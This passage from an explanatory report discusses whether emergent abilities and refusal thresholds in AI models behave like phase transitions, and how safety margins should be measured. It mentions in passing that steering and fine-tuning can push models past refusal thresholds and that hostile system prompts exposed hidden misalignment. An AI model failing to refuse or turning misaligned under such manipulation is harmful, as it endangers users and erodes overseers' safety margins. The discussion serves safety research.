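Seidler and Abel (2025) ran a real experiment of this kind on image classifiers. In *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise*, they added noise to test images and recorded how accuracy fell in networks from the EfficientNet family. Across eight standard versions, with 5.3 to 66 million parameters, the drop became sharper with size. They considered this range, about a factor of 10, inadequate for a power law and called for a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They then trained smaller networks, starting at 10,000 parameters, and found that the width of the drop shrank roughly as the number of parameters to the power −0.27 over a factor of 1,000. At that rate, halving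 the width takes about 13 times as many parameters, and the invented models span only a factor of 16.

Even this result does not establish a phase transition. The smallest networks classify poorly even without noise, so part of the trend may reflect their low starting accuracy. A larger network is also a different system, so sampling experiments are better off using text length as the size variable, provided the text fits in the model's context window.

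The choice of which size to increase has mattered in earlier work on random grammars. DeGiuli argued that a random language model, whose grammar rules are chosen at random, has a phase transition, but Kühn and Rosenow cite later work that found no sharp transition in that model when the vocabulary is finite. *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* does find one in simulations of a related grammar, where the range of interaction stays fixed as sentences get longer. A claim that a transition sharpens with size therefore has to specify which quantity grows and which quantities stay fixed.

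### Thresholds made by the metric

Before running any of these experiments, it is worth checking whether the scoring rule created the threshold. Suppose a grader accepts a 30-token answer only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the exact-match score is p<sup>30</sup>:

| Accuracy per token | Exact-match score |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.04 |
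| 0.98 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.74 |

Accuracy per token rises by nine percentage points, while the score rises by about 70. A small test set can exaggerate the jump. With 20 questions, a model with 0.90 accuracy per token has a 42% chance of scoring zero, which would make the ability look absent.

This effect is central to a dispute about emergent abilities. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined these as abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack, so researchers can't predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. The idea worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

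Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the metric produced many of these jumps. They gave arithmetic problems to four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Exact-match accuracy jumped on answers of four or five digits, but the improvement was smooth when they scored the same outputs by the number of corrections each answer needed. When they kept exact match but added many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

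Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade. They then made image classifiers appear to acquire an ability suddenly by changing only the metric, so that a success required getting several images in a row right. They wrote that some abilities might still really appear abruptly.

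Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, objected to changing the metric because a smoother metric reveals little about the result that users care about. If a program has to be entirely correct to run, an abrupt rise in exact match is a real change in usefulness even if nothing abrupt happened in the network. They kept the strict metric and sampled answers until one passed, up to 100,000 times per question. A first success on the 20,000th attempt gives an estimated pass rate of 0.005%, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

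At this resolution, small models improved steadily. Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the pass rate of a 2.4-billion-parameter model on a set of programming problems. They predicted 5.987%, and the actual rate was 5.990%. The same method missed by 2% to 19% in three other comparisons, so the near-perfect match was partly luck. On five of eight tasks with deliberately unnatural patterns, performance accelerated faster than their scaling law allowed. Finer measurement removed the apparent jump from zero but did not make these tasks easy to predict.

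### Where the dispute stands

Later work found jumps that survive a change of metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams during training. The probability of the correct choice, accuracy and a squared-error score all started to improve only once the pre-training loss fell below a certain value. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks where jumps remain, including modular arithmetic and phonetic transcription. It also criticizes the emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get an emergence score of 8.5, below the cut-off despite the final jump of 70 points.

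A different explanation is that researchers usually train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of random seeds and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that had learned the general method and those that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous loss.

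When a graph has only one run per size, a jump from failure to success can therefore be real for those runs while its position is largely chance. Suppose the chance of a successful run is 20%, 50% and 80% at three sizes. One run at each size has a 64% chance of showing a single jump from failure to success, and that jump is equally likely to fall between the first two sizes or the last two.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its final attention layer and output layer, then retrained it from 80 seeds. When 10% of the training data came from a multiple-choice exam, one group of runs scored near zero and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The split therefore mostly reflected whether the model had learned to answer in the required format, so it is weaker evidence about reasoning or knowledge.

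In 2026, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reported that the probability of the correct token rose sharply at randomly varying points, both during training and across model sizes. Patching a handful of attention heads could produce an ability before it appeared on its own. This is good evidence that a specific mechanism changed, which no choice of metric would explain. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reported simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

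By November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* had concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which behavioural transitions reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms. The strongest form of the metric argument, that jumps generally disappear under better measurement, therefore no longer holds, but the argument still applies to any claim based on exact match alone. A jump that still appears under a continuous metric must also pass the size test before it counts as a phase transition.

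*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking the metric, the subset of questions, the prompt and the mechanism. Experiments that sweep training time also need to compare the checkpoints on either side of a sharp change, to see whether the change lasts. Arnold and colleagues found sharp changes in the outputs of a Pythia model near training checkpoints 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000, but this comparison showed that they were isolated outliers, because the outputs returned close to their earlier state at the next checkpoint.

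### Whether a margin below a threshold is a margin of safety

An experimenter needs to know the failure rate at a given distance on the knob's axis before treating that distance as a margin of safety. If refusals in the largest invented model in each case follow a simple S-curve, then at a steering strength 0.3 below the midpoint, the model with a width of 0.30 fails to refuse 1.2% of the time, while the model with a width of 0.075 fails about twice in 100 million.

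The second figure is an extrapolation that no ordinary test could confirm. If 1,000 harmful prompts produce no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate on such prompts is below about 0.3%. Rare failures may also have a separate cause that the fitted curve doesn't include, such as an unusual phrasing.

Small errors in setting the knob or locating the midpoint matter much more when the transition is narrow. Moving from 0.05 below the midpoint to 0.05 above it raises the failure rate from 32% to 68% in the wide case and from 5% to 95% in the narrow one. Far below the threshold, however, a narrow transition is safer than a wide one.

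With hysteresis, an upward sweep may overestimate the threshold, so a margin measured from it may not be real. A different starting point or a longer wait could still produce the change below that threshold. A usable margin should start from the lowest threshold found in either sweep direction. Fine-tuning calls for similar caution, because hostile system prompts exposed misalignment that ordinary tests had missed.

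A margin on one knob can also disappear when someone turns another. In the worked example for the persona equation, steering with m = 1 lowered the threshold from 36 examples to 16, so a limit of 16 examples would have no margin. The useful result is therefore the whole boundary between safe and unsafe combinations, or at least the lowest threshold across all the settings that users can reach.

Mapping that boundary can take many measurements, since ten values of each of five knobs make 100,000 combinations. If the knobs' effects on the log-odds add, an experimenter can fit each effect separately and test far fewer combinations. The best places to test this assumption are the corners of the grid, where several knobs are near their limits at once.

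### Whether a threshold carries over

Physics gives little reason to expect the same threshold in another model, since even magnets that share critical exponents can have different critical temperatures. If anything carries over, it is how the width of the transition changes with size.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) registered two predictions of this kind before scoring the models. The first was that restraint in giving advice would appear at middle model sizes, for example between the mini and base versions of GPT-5.4. The second was that better handling of safety would appear between the smallest sizes. Both predictions failed in all four closed model families. For GPT-5.4, the difference in advice restraint was 0.05, against a criterion of 0.50, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation). Emotional calibration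 did show jumps, but at different sizes in different families. A score that ran in the wrong direction had also produced large jumps in three of the four families before the error was found.

A threshold may carry over from one model to another when it depends on something the models share. Seidler and Abel report the same critical noise level for all eight standard EfficientNets, at about step 1,846 of their schedule. By the usual formula for adding noise, only about 3% of the image's original amplitude remains at that step. The shared threshold probably reflects how little of the image is left. If so, it would carry over to other classifiers given the same images and noise, but not to a different dataset. Models that share a tokenizer or a set of fine-tuning examples might share thresholds for similar reasons.

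An experimenter should remeasure a few points around a threshold before relying on it in a new setting. This takes far fewer measurements than a full sweep and shows whether the threshold has moved.

### Whether to expect warning signs

Different kinds of change give different amounts of warning. Near a continuous transition, correlations and fluctuations grow, so repeated runs should start to differ more. A first-order transition can occur while correlations are still short, with little visible change beforehand. A crossover usually produces a few early failures, which the tester can see if they take enough samples.

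Variation between seeds may be a useful early sign of abilities learned in training. In the addition experiments, some runs succeeded at sizes well below the one where most did. If a tenth of runs would succeed at a given size, ten seeds have a 65% chance of including at least one success. Training ten copies of a frontier model is unrealistic, so this approach is limited to smaller models and fine-tuning.

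Average scores can hide other signs of an approaching threshold. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* divides test questions by difficulty. As models grow, performance on easy questions rises, falls, then rises again, while performance on hard questions falls and then rises. These opposing trends can make the overall score look flat. The second rise on easy questions begins close to the emergence threshold, so it may give little warning. Patching attention heads could give more warning because it can reveal an ability that the model doesn't yet show on its own, but a tester has to know which ability and which heads to look for.

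Extrapolating a smooth early trend is also risky. Hu and colleagues suggest that accelerated emergence happens when a network contains several circuits that can solve a task and a faster-improving one takes over. In an invented example, one circuit's pass rate is e<sup>−8N<sup>−0.2</sup></sup> and another's is e<sup>−40N<sup>−0.8</sup></sup>, where N is size relative to the smallest model. The better circuit determines the result. The observed pass rate is 0.03% at N = 1 and 0.6% at N = 10, both from the first circuit. Extending that trend gives 4% at N = 100, but the actual rate is 37% because the second circuit has taken over. Hu and colleagues found that such a two-circuit formula fitted their curves better than the ordinary law. They acknowledge that a good fit does not confirm the mechanism, particularly since the formula has more adjustable constants.

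### Whether the physics is needed

A sceptic could argue that these experiments don't need the comparison with magnets. Safety researchers would need only a careful sweep of two knobs, a fitted formula and some points held back to test it, and the physics vocabulary would only add suggestions that the data don't support. The persona experiment supports this view, because its formula needs no physics. Calling the 50% line a "phase boundary" doesn't improve the predictions, and may lead readers to expect a sharpening that the formula excludes.

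A sweep describes the settings inside its grid, but many safety decisions concern longer texts, larger models or more attempts than anyone has tested. At 1 billion parameters, the two invented cases have the same width, so a sweep of that model alone could not distinguish them. With finite-size scaling, the experimenter can work out which further measurement would distinguish them and what to expect at the next size. Physics also gives a reason to reverse a sweep, which someone who only wanted a map of failure rates might never do. Greenspan and colleagues defend renormalization on similarly practical grounds, arguing that the framework suggests concrete questions and ways in which interpretability methods can fail, without claiming that neural networks are strictly renormalizable.

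This reply to the sceptic works only for experiments that vary a size or reverse a sweep. Few published experiments on refusal, personas or fine-tuning do either, and the sceptic is right about the ones that don't. A table of failure rates for each combination of the two knob settings would be more useful to a safety team than naming a phase.
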